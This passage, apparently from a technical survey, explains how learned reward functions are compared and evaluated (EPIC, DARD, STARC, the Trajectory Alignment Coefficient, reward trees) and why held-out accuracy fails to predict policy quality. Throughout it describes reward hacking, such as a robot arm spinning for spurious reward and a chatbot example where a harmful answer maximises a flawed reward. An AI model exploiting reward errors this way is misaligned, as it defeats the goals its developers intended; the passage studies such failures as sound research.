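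The chain can be worked by hand with γ = 1 and states drawn uniformly. If the true reward is 0 for every move except B to C, its canonical values for A to B and B to C are 2/9 and 5/9. The learned reward that gives −0.5 for stepping back, with the same potential applied to all other moves, has the same two canonical values, and its distance from the true reward is 0. If the learned reward is instead 0 for every move except the two forward ones, the values are 7/18 and 4/18. Over all nine pairs of states, the correlation between this reward's canonical values and those of the true reward is 0.71, and the distance is 0.38. EPIC therefore distinguishes two learned rewards that have identical returns on the direct route.

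A small distance also limits regret, the true return lost by following a policy instead of the best available one. Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward and K measures how badly the coverage distribution under-represents the transitions that the two optimal policies make. With γ = 0.99 the factor in front of D is 1,600 times K times the size of the reward, so the guarantee is weak unless D is tiny.

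The measured results are more encouraging. In a maze with one wall, a reward learned by regression on the true values was at a distance of 0.036 from the true reward, and one learned from preferences was at 0.069. Policies trained on them had returns of −5.5 and −5.6, compared with −5.2 for a policy trained on the true reward. Two rewards learned by adversarial imitation of an expert were at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and policies trained on them had returns of −27 and −31. The first two rewards also produced better policies than the last two in a second maze with the wall moved, although the researchers had measured the distances only in the first maze.

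### Impossible transitions

The nine pairs in the worked example include a jump directly from A to C, which no action produces. EPIC averages over such jumps because they may become possible if the environment changes. This is risky for a learned reward. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room, for which the learned reward is arbitrary because nothing in training resembles it.

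Their replacement, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), keeps the correlation and changes the averages. It draws next states from a model of the environment, so S′ is somewhere the agent could go from s, and S″ somewhere it could go from s′:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

The last term can still pair states that no single action connects, but those states are usually close together. Wulfe and colleagues compared both measures on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target, using transitions from random actions. A policy trained on the true reward scored 82.4.

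| Reward compared with the true one | EPIC | DARD | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward with shaping | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped reward, with noise on impossible transitions | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Learned by regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC ranks the preference-trained reward as closer to the true reward than the regression-trained one, although the policy trained on the preference-trained reward earned less than half as much return. DARD ranks the two correctly, but the gap of 0.014 between their distances gives little indication of how much the returns differ.

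DARD needs a good model of the environment and assumes that the environment will stay the same. Wulfe and colleagues also found it unsuitable when nearby transitions all have almost the same reward, such as when a robot moves in tiny steps and its reward is its distance to a goal. In these cases, the remaining differences are mostly noise in the learned reward.

### STARC and bounds on regret

In *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison), Skalse and colleagues object to both EPIC and DARD. EPIC's regret bound grows with the size of the reward function, but the gap in return between the best and worst policies is what matters. If that gap is 1, a policy that loses 1 has failed completely, yet a bound of 100 would permit it. EPIC can also give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically. DARD came with no regret bound, and impossible transitions can still affect it.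 Their counterexample has three states in a cycle, where every action leads to the next state. Two rewards that are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones have a positive DARD distance, although every policy earns zero return under both.

A STARC distance removes S′-redistribution as well as shaping, divides each reward by its size, and measures the distance between the results. One way to do the first part uses the value $V^\pi(s)$, the average return from state s under some fixed policy π, which can be random:

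$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

The next state S′ follows the environment's real probabilities, so impossible transitions drop out. Skalse and colleagues proved that the resulting distance d bounds the worst-case loss from both sides. Let J(π) be a policy's average true return, Ĵ(π) its average predicted return, and Δ the gap in true return between the best and worst policies. Then

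$$L\,d\,\Delta\;\le\;\max_{\hat J(\pi_2)\ge\hat J(\pi_1)}\big[J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)\big]\;\le\;U\,d\,\Delta$$

The quantity in the middle is the most true return an agent could lose by switching from one policy to another that scores at least as high under the learned reward. L and U are positive constants that depend on the environment and the chosen version of the distance but not on the two rewards. A small distance therefore rules out a large loss. If the distance is large, at least one such switch would lose a lot of true return, although training may never lead to it.

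Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, because regret is zero under any reward when actions don't affect what happens next. STARC avoids this problem by defining the distance for one environment, so unlike EPIC, it doesn't cover unseen environments.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, and the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. Distances estimated from samples are less accurate. For a robot arm, a shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0 but came out at 0.90, on a version of the scale where the exact opposite of the true reward came out at 1.71. The estimates still put the five rewards they tested in the right order. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*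 (2024) notes that almost all pairs of reward functions fall in the middle of the scale, so a distance there is no better than an arbitrary reward would get.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that estimating the values STARC needs can take about as much computation as training a policy, which these measures were meant to avoid. EPIC and DARD need less computation but become unreliable when the data contain few of the possible transitions. For example, a ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 pairs of start and end states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can produce fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo and colleagues add more averaging terms to EPIC's canonical form to handle such gaps.

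### Comparing a reward with a human ranking

All of these distances require the true reward or a trusted substitute. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient requires only a person's ranking of trajectories. It uses Kendall's tau-b to compare that ranking with the ranking by predicted return. In the self-driving car example, a return of −50 for a crash ranks the policy that crashes one time in ten above staying parked, and most people would reverse that pair. With a safe trip and a certain crash added, the two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Muslimani and colleagues proved that shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged only if the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

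In the first user study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world. Their choice trained the better policy 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient.

The 2026 sequel, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, set a harder task. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must touch down on a pad. All saw the returns their weights gave to pairs of trajectories, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six practitioners' final reward functions landed on the pad in 63% of runs, against 20% for the other five, and the six reported a 30% lower workload. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but with groups this small its size is very uncertain. Tuning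 was laborious in both groups, averaging 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without.

The second half of the paper turns the coefficient into a training loss, Soft-TAC. The count of agreeing and disagreeing pairs becomes a smooth function of the difference in returns:

$$\mathcal{L}=1-\mathbb{E}\big[y\tanh\big(\alpha\,[\hat G(A)-\hat G(B)]\big)\big]$$

where y is 1 if the person preferred trajectory A and −1 if B, and α sets how quickly the function levels off. The usual preference loss keeps growing as a prediction gets worse, so a few mistaken labels can pull hard on the reward. Soft-TAC levels off, and a badly mispredicted pair has almost no influence.

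| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Usual loss | Built-in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, share of landings on the pad | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Reacher, true return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, true return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

The difference was statistically significant only in Gran Turismo, a racing game. There the usual loss gave progress along the track a weight of 0.5, because a subset of mispredicted pairs cancelled out the rest, while Soft-TAC gave it a weight of 7.0. Soft-TAC's tolerance of such pairs could be a drawback for finding misgeneralisation. When a few correct labels contradict an otherwise successful reward, as in the rare FoodLava pairs where one sprite enters the food and the other stops just short, a loss that gives those labels less weight may preserve the error.

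### How far apart, but not where

Gleave and colleagues also built a reward, Mirage, to make their own measure, EPIC, fail. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the maze wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 over transitions from random actions, less than half that of the best learned reward, and 0.00005 over an expert's transitions. Yet policies trained on Mirage earned −30.4, about as little as those trained on the worst learned reward. The distances were small because neither the random agent nor the expert often went near the spot.

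Mixing random and expert actions took the agent past the wall and raised the distance to 0.397. The higher distance shows that Mirage has an error, but not where the error is. One of the rewards learned by adversarial imitation had a distance of 0.404 on the same mixture, and the two distances don't show that Mirage needs correcting in only one place. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient has the same limitation, and some participants in the 2025 study found the score too aggregated to use without a chart of the individual trajectories. The 2026 sequel leaves to future work the task of identifying which components of a reward function are misaligned.

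## Why is accuracy on held-out preferences not enough?

Most developers have no true reward to compare with, so they rely on test accuracy, which needs only labelled comparisons. They set aside some of the comparisons, fit the learned reward to the rest, and calculate the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred trajectory gets the higher predicted return. This exposes a reward that has merely memorised its training pairs. But the held-out pairs usually come from the same kind of behaviour as the training pairs, and a policy trained on the reward can end up behaving very differently.

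### Three robot tasks

Tien and colleagues measured how well high test accuracy indicates a good learned reward in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a patient's mouth with a spoon, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones to produce 324 trajectories, ranging from skilled to aimless. An oracle labelled all 52,326 possible pairs, and a neural network learned a reward from the labels. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories.

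They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and scored both policies with both rewards. The results are averages over three runs.

| Task and test accuracy | Policy trained on | Predicted return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 96.6% | learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| | true reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding, 97.6% | learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
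| | true reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch Scratching, 92.8% | learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| | true reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

In all three tasks, the policy with the higher predicted return had the lower true return. Poor training can't explain this, because the policy trained on the learned reward did very well on that reward. In a fourth task, HalfCheetah, the policy trained on the learned reward again did badly, with a true return of 1,237 against 3,447 for the other policy, but its predicted return was also lower, at 191 against 816. The learned reward had therefore ranked the two policies correctly, and the training algorithm had failed to find the better one.

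More data raised test accuracy in all three tasks but did not always improve the policy. In Reacher, going from 780 to 7,140 comparisons raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.2% and the true return from −13.3 to −11.9. Going to 52,326 comparisons raised accuracy to 96.6%, but the true return fell to −42.7. In Feeding, more data did help, and the success rate rose from 6% to 44% and then to 60%.

### How a reward comes to depend on the wrong feature

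The learned reward in Feeding could do well on the test pairs because the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth equals the distance between them as long as the spoon is in front of the face. Let x be this difference in centimetres, negative when the spoon is behind the face, and suppose the true reward is −|x| and the learned reward is −x. At x = 10 both are −10, but at x = −10 the true reward is −10 and the learned reward is +10. Tien and colleagues found the error with a saliency map, which shows how much the learned reward changes when each input changes slightly. The effect of the spoon's position was nearly constant, but in a correct reward it would reverse once the spoon passed the mouth.

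In Reacher, the policy folded its arm and spun it. The learned reward correctly ranked trajectories with a folded arm below trajectories that reached the target, but it also rose slightly with joint speed, because speed and true reward happened to be slightly correlated in the training data. A small weight on speed does little harm while speeds are low. If the weight is 0.01, a speed of 5 adds only 0.05 to the reward, but a speed of 500 adds 5. Spinning fast therefore gave the policy more learned reward than reaching the target did.

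Deleting irrelevant inputs removes only some kinds of causal confusion. In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force used, so joint speed is irrelevant. Tien and colleagues call such inputs distractor features. When they removed these from the reward network's input a few at a time, the policy improved almost in proportion to the number removed. In Feeding, removing them brought no clear benefit, because the reward network had misused the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does affect the true reward.

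Rewards learned from two imperfect simulated judges had test accuracies at least as high as rewards learned from perfect labels, but produced far worse policies. One judge chose at random with the probabilities of the Bradley–Terry model, which made about 3% of its labels wrong. The other skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor. Some models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% also did worse than models with 98.5% that had learned from less data.

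Larger reward networks did not reliably help either. Measuring the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards on both the reward's training data and the trained policy's behaviour suggests why.

| Learned reward | Distance on reward-learning data | Distance on the policy's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
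| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Food visible to the reward | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Food hidden from the reward | 0.684 | 0.699 |

Noisy labels and a larger network each brought the learned reward closer to the true reward on the reward-learning data, but moved it further away on the behaviour the policy later produced. Selecting a reward by its distance on the reward-learning data would have picked the wrong one in both cases.

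The last two rows come from a version of Feeding in which the reward network could not observe the food. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded in 4% of runs. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded in 99% of runs, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task. In this case, the distance on the reward-learning data did indicate a problem.

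Sometimes a reward network has all the information it needs but doesn't combine it correctly. In Itch Scratching, a scratch requires touching the right place, moving the point of contact and not pressing too hard. The network could observe all three, but it didn't learn to combine them even with perfect labels, more data and no distractors. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added a single input that recorded whether a scratch had taken place.

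Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) deliberately set up causal confusion in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. Their agent carries a glass of water through a grid world, and the water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recorded trajectories that go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water is as good a sign of success as being at the goal. In a version with a row of lava to cross, ordinary preference learning produced an average return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. The spread was wide because some runs learned to reward calm water and others the goal. Asking for labels on the trajectories expected to be most informative, and sorting them into a complete ranking, raised the average to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0. With five runs per method, the evidence for the improvement is modest.

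*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which a robot arm must handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for each task, the larger cube always had the same colour. A reward learned for picking up the larger cube was 98% accurate on new preference pairs with the usual colours and 54% accurate when the colours were swapped. When the network's input was camera images, accuracy on one task fell from 100% to 5%. An accuracy that far below chance means the reward depended almost entirely on colour.

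Their remedy is to ask for a reason with each label, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward network represents trajectories, and training lets only the part of the representation along this direction explain the preference. In the picking task, accuracy with swapped colours rose from 54% to 82%, and it was still 78% when only a quarter of the labels came with reasons. Adding more comparisons without reasons helped only marginally. A program wrote the reasons in these experiments, and people's reasons may be vaguer or wrong.

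### Why a small average error allows a large loss

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied the problem mathematically. They use the term error-regret mismatch for a learned reward that has a small average error on its training distribution but whose optimal policy has a large regret. In symbols, the learned reward satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)|}{\text{range}(R)}\right]\le\varepsilon$$

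but the policy $\hat\pi$ that is best under $\hat R$ has

$$\text{Reg}(\hat\pi)=\frac{\max_\pi J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)}{\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)}\ge L$$

Here D is the distribution of states and actions in the training data, the range of R is the gap between its highest and lowest values, and J is the average true return. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Fluri and colleagues call D safe for a given ε and L if no learned reward can meet both conditions.

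A chatbot that receives a dangerous request makes a small example. Suppose it has only three possible answers.

| Answer | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Vague reply | 49% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmful answer in an unusual style | 1% | 0 | 1.1 |

The learned reward is wrong only for the harmful answer, so its average error is 0.01 × 1.1, or 0.011. If we draw pairs of different answers from the training data, it ranks about 96% of them correctly, about the same as in the robot tasks. But the best policy under this reward always gives the harmful answer, and its regret is 1.

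A smaller error would have prevented this. For the harmful answer to come out on top, the learned reward must close a gap of 1 between it and the refusal. The cheapest way is to raise the reward of the harmful answer, because that answer is so rare, and this adds at least 0.01 to the average error. With an error below 0.01, the policy therefore cannot choose the harmful answer. Fluri and colleagues proved a general version of this, in which a distribution that covers every state and action is safe whenever

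$$\varepsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range}(J)}{\text{range}(R)}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L$$

For the chatbot, which acts only once (γ = 0), the formula with L = 1 gives 0.007, a little stricter than the exact limit of 0.01. The important factor is the minimum, the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the training data. If the harmful answer appeared in one in a million training examples, the average error would have to be below about one in a million. A realistic task has so many states and actions that some are bound to be extremely rare, and no one could train a reward model to the required accuracy.

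The second half of the result fixes the permitted error at ε. If the states and actions of some bad policy together make up less than ε of the training data, then D is unsafe, because a learned reward can be right on the rest of the data and badly wrong on that part. In some tasks, no distribution is safe. With ε = 0.01 and 100 different harmful styles, at least one style must make up 1% of the data or less, however the developers collect it. This is plausible for a language model, which can phrase a harmful answer in many languages and formats.

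An experiment in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows the same effect of coverage. Labels drawn from the base model's own outputs covered a bad state only one time in a hundred, and regret stayed at or near its starting value no matter how many labels were used. When sampling reached the rare states more often, 64 labels removed nearly all of the regret.

Lukas Fluri notes in a summary of the theoretical work that its results concern the worst case. A single bad reward function makes a distribution unsafe, even if training would be very unlikely to produce it. We therefore cannot infer from the proofs how often learned rewards fail in practice. In the robot experiments, training did produce such reward functions in some tasks, even with tens of thousands of correct labels.

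### What regularisation repairs

Developers who train language models usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. This is a form of regularisation. The agent then maximises its predicted return minus λ times the penalty, where λ sets how strong the penalty is. The most common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a task with a single action, the best policy under this penalty is

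$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\hat R(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the chatbot's reference policy gives the three answers in the same proportions as the training data, and λ is 0.1. With the learned reward in the table, the penalty reduces how often the trained policy gives the harmful answer from always to about 5% of the time. But if the learned reward for the harmful answer is 2 instead of 1.1, the policy gives it 99.8% of the time, even though the average error is still only 0.02.

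Rarer harmful answers are harder to guard against. If the reference policy gives the harmful answer one time in a million, a learned reward of 2.8 is enough to make the trained policy give it about 99% of the time. As the answer gets rarer, the reward needed grows only logarithmically, while the answer's contribution to the average error shrinks in proportion to its probability. In this example, that contribution is about three in a million.

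Fluri and colleagues proved that, for regularised training in general, the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy if the training data cover every state and action and the error is small enough, unless the reference policy was already the best one under the true reward and the same penalty. But they also proved that, for any fixed error and penalty strength, a data distribution that gives too little weight to the worst behaviour is still unsafe. Similarly, the usual language-model method, with preference labels and a KL penalty, is unsafe whenever every prompt has some bad answer that the reference model is sufficiently unlikely to give.

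Tien and colleagues tried a penalty of this kind in their robot tasks. They trained a second network to distinguish the reward-learning data from the policy's behaviour, used it to estimate how far the two diverged, and subtracted that estimate from the reward. The policies did even worse, apparently because the agent could now exploit errors in the second network as well.

Collecting new labels as the policy changed did not fix the problem either. Tien and colleagues ran a preliminary test with 50 rounds, in each of which they sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled them and updated the reward. The policy remained poor even though test error stayed very low. Ibarz and colleagues had found that continuing feedback prevented lasting reward hacking in Atari, so new labels evidently help in some tasks but not others.

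### A reward that works for only one agent

When a policy is trained alongside a learned reward, the policy's good behaviour is weak evidence that the reward is right. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested the reward itself by freezing it, training a new agent on it from scratch, and scoring that agent with the true reward. They call the new agent the relearner. The sampler is the original agent, which trains alongside the reward and supplies the trajectories for labelling. Ibarz and colleagues had already run the same test in Atari, but McKinney and colleagues wanted to know what makes the relearner fail.

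One experiment used HalfCheetah, where a simulated robot has to run. It kept the number of comparisons at 2,000 and varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of labelling, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. Samplers that trained longer earned higher true returns, but the relearners trained on their rewards earned lower ones. Choosing a reward by its sampler's performance would therefore have selected the worst one for training relearners.

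McKinney and colleagues suspect the cause is the selection of trajectories the judge saw. A sampler with a long training budget soon runs well, so most of its clips show good running, and few show how an agent gets there from clumsy movement. The learned reward then gives little guidance to a new agent, which starts out clumsy. With the shorter budget, the clips covered the whole range of skill. The effect may depend on the task, since longer training did not cause this harm in a small grid world.

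A second grid world has an inside room and an outside room with a narrow gap between them, and the agent earns true reward for staying inside. The samplers spent nearly all their time inside, so few labels concerned the outside room, and the learned reward was often high there for no reason. McKinney and colleagues call these high values reward delusions. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

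When the researchers averaged five reward networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The networks all learned from labels about the inside room and mostly agreed there, but they made different errors outside, which averaging reduces. If the errors are independent, averaging five networks makes them about 45% as large as one network's. Averaging made almost no difference to the samplers, so testing only the samplers would have missed the benefit. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the networks share, such as the one involving signed distance in Feeding, which the training data lead every network to make.

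### A wrong reward that trains a good policy

Learned rewards can also be badly wrong and do no harm. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid world from one image before the agent's move and one after it. A goal block appears in the top left or bottom right corner, and the true reward is 1 when the agent reaches and covers the block, and 0 otherwise. The network learned from the true reward values on an expert's moves, which give far more information than preferences do.

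Michaud and colleagues first made saliency maps to find out what the network had learned. They computed the gradient of the predicted reward with respect to every pixel, which is large where a pixel's brightness strongly affects the prediction. The gradients were large in the image from after the move and small in the one from before it. This was odd, because the correct rule uses the first image to locate the goal block and the second to check whether the agent is on top of it. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network was using a shortcut and predicting a reward of 1 whenever no goal block was visible after the move. This works on the training data because an agent that reaches the block hides it, and the block is visible otherwise.

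They tested the guess with counterfactual transitions, which are pairs of images made by hand to show situations that never occur in the task.

| Hand-made transition | Correct reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, and the agent reaches one | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks, and the agent reaches one | 1 | well below 0 |

The saliency map suggested that the network was penalising visible goal blocks instead of rewarding the agent for reaching one, and the hand-made images confirmed it.

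Michaud and colleagues then built a version of the task with goal blocks in both corners. The predicted reward was now slightly negative everywhere except at a goal, where it was close to 0 and wrong by about 1. Yet policies trained on it earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. The likely reason is that reaching a goal still hid one of the two blocks, so the predicted reward was still higher for that move than for any other. The error therefore left the best behaviour unchanged, as the harmless differences between reward functions do.

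The same reward would fail in other environments. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. An agent maximising the learned reward would go straight to this object and get a true return of zero.

In Atari games, where single pixels mean little, they blurred one patch of the screen at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. The ball had the largest effect in Breakout, while in Seaquest it was the score display, which changes at the same moment as the reward arrives. With the display removed, the predictions in Seaquest became very noisy, but policies trained on them still reached 58% of the return of policies trained on the true reward, compared with 41% when the display was left in place.

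A saliency map is better for explaining a reward than for predicting whether it will do harm. It responds to any change in the reward's output, even one that leaves the best policy unchanged, and it can give little weight to a small change that reverses the order of the two best states. Michaud and colleagues warn that a clean result does not show the reward is safe.

### How well accuracy predicts the policy

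Research since 2025 has explained part of the mismatch by following how a policy changes during training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) divides reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones. It analyses policy gradient training, the usual method for language models, which makes an output more likely when its reward is above the policy's current average. An error is usually benign if the wrongly scored output's reward is still below that average, because training then tends to make that output less likely anyway.

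Errors on outputs that the starting policy almost never produces can also be benign, because a policy that starts with a tiny chance of giving the harmful answer may not find it in a short training run. For the error to stay benign, that starting chance must be exponentially smaller as training gets longer, so the protection weakens with more optimisation. Shang and colleagues consider the policy that training reaches after a limited time, whereas Fluri and colleagues treat rare behaviour as the main danger because they consider the policy that is best under the learned reward.

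A beneficial error makes training faster than the true reward would. In one simulation, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the starting policy produces the mediocre output much more often than the best one, a policy trained on the true reward first settles on the mediocre output and can stay there for a very long time. A reward that wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1 sends the policy directly to the best one, even though that score would count as a mistake when measuring test accuracy.

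Shang and colleagues used these results to adjust the accuracy measure so that it does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected output scores below the policy's average reward. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model in place of the true reward. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

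These correlations are weak partly because accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the starting policy produces, even if it ranks the outputs perfectly. A reward model can give widely spaced scores to one policy's outputs and nearly equal scores to another's, so the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another.

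Accuracy still carries some information. In *ResponseRank* (2025), learning the strength of each preference generally raised reward accuracy in simulated control tasks, and the policies improved too. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for the reward models of language models, roughly indicate which reward models are poor, but policies trained with those scoring above about 50 out of 100 were all similarly good. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) likewise found clear differences in how well several learned rewards predicted preferences, but almost none between the policies trained on them from fixed datasets.

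Reward models with similar accuracy can also produce policies of different quality. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), two reward models with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters predicted preferences about equally well, but the larger one produced clearly better policies. *RewardBench 2* found that even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve a policy built from a different base model than their own, which their scores could not have shown because they were measured without the policy.

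## How is a tree-structured reward function learned?

Test accuracy and trained policies can show that a learned reward is wrong, but not where. Finding the error in a neural network takes saliency maps or hand-made test cases. This is easier with a reward tree because people can read its rules directly.

The tree puts each step of a trajectory through a series of tests, and each test compares one feature with a threshold. Bewley and Lecue give an example with one state variable s and one action variable a, both between 0 and 1. If s is below 0.5, the reward is −1. Otherwise the reward is 1 if a is at least 0.6, and 0 if it is not. The tree has three end points, or leaves, and each covers a rectangle on a plot of s against a. With more features, each leaf is a box in more dimensions. The predicted return of a trajectory is the number of steps it spends in each leaf, multiplied by that leaf's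 reward $r_l$ and added up:

$$\hat G(\tau)=\sum_l n_l(\tau)\,r_l$$

Gradient descent does not work on such a tree because a small change to a threshold either moves no steps or moves some abruptly into another leaf, so the loss has no useful slope. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) uses smooth tests so that gradient descent works. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, object that trees trained this way mix several features in each test, which makes them much harder to read. Their own method, which Bewley and Lecue introduced and Bewley and colleagues refined in 2022, first estimates a return for each trajectory, then shares the returns among the leaves, grows the tree by adding tests, and prunes it.

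### Estimating a return for each trajectory

The labels form a graph in which each trajectory is a point and each label is an arrow from the rejected trajectory to the preferred one. The algorithm first estimates a return g for each trajectory from this graph alone, ignoring the states and actions. In the refined version, Bewley and colleagues fit these estimates by minimising the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Each g can take any value, whereas a neural reward model has to compute returns from states and actions.

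Only differences between the returns affect this loss, so the algorithm has to fix their scale separately. It makes their standard deviation equal to the average trajectory length and shifts them so that either the lowest or the highest is zero. All the leaf rewards then have the same sign, which Bewley and colleagues find easier to interpret. The choice of sign matters when the agent can end a run. In their landing task, a run ends when the aircraft reaches the runway, so they made the rewards negative so that the agent would not gain reward by staying in the air.

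Bewley and Lecue used Thurstone's model, which turns each label into a target difference between the returns of two trajectories. A label of 0.9 becomes 1.28, because 90% of a standard normal distribution lies below that value, and a tie becomes 0. Least squares then finds the returns that best fit all the targets. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with a label of 0.9. All three targets are 1.28, but they can't all be met because the difference between A and C must equal the sum of the other two. The best fit is 0.85 for A, 0 for B and −0.85 for C. The method works only if a chain of comparisons links every pair of trajectories, because unlinked groups can't be placed on the same scale.

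They had also tried the Bradley–Terry model and rejected it. It gave most trajectories estimates near zero and a few estimates thousands of times larger, and a single wrong label could reorder the whole ranking. Bewley and colleagues later fitted the same model by gradient descent and found that the choice of model made little difference, so the earlier trouble may have come from the fitting algorithms.

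### Sharing each return among the leaves

No label shows which steps of a trajectory earned the preference, so the algorithm assumes that they all contributed equally. If trajectory i has $T_i$ steps, each step gets a share $g_i/T_i$ of its estimated return. The reward of a leaf is the average share of all the steps that fall in it:

$$r_l=\frac{\sum_i n_{il}\,g_i/T_i}{\sum_i n_{il}}$$

where $n_{il}$ is the number of steps that trajectory i spends in leaf l.

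Suppose two trajectories of 10 steps have estimated returns of 10 and 0, and the tree has two leaves, X and Y.

| | Steps in X | Steps in Y | Estimated return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 6 | 4 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Loser | 2 | 8 | 0 | 4.2 |
| **Leaf reward** | 0.75 | 0.33 | | |

Each of the winner's steps has a share of 1, and each of the loser's steps has a share of 0. Six of the eight steps in X are the winner's, so the reward for X is 6/8, or 0.75. Four of the twelve steps in Y are the winner's, so the reward for Y is 4/12, or about 0.33. The winner's predicted return is therefore 6 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.33, or about 5.8.

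The predicted returns are in the right order, but averaging has shrunk the gap between them from 10 to 1.7. Averaging also keeps every leaf's reward at or below the highest share, which is 1 here, so no 10-step trajectory can have a predicted return above 10. The neural network in the Reacher experiment had no such limit, and its reward kept rising as the arm spun faster.

Least squares would fit this example better. Rewards of 2 for X and −0.5 for Y reproduce both estimated returns exactly, but they also give 10 steps in X a predicted return of 20. Bewley and Lecue tried this method first and found it brittle, because it gave extreme rewards to leaves that only very good or very bad trajectories had visited, even for a single step. They also tried TrueSkill, Microsoft's rating system for video-game players, treating leaves as players and trajectories as teams. It produced plausible rewards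 for a fixed tree, but they would have had to rerun it for every possible split, which would have taken seconds each time.

### How equal shares can misplace reward

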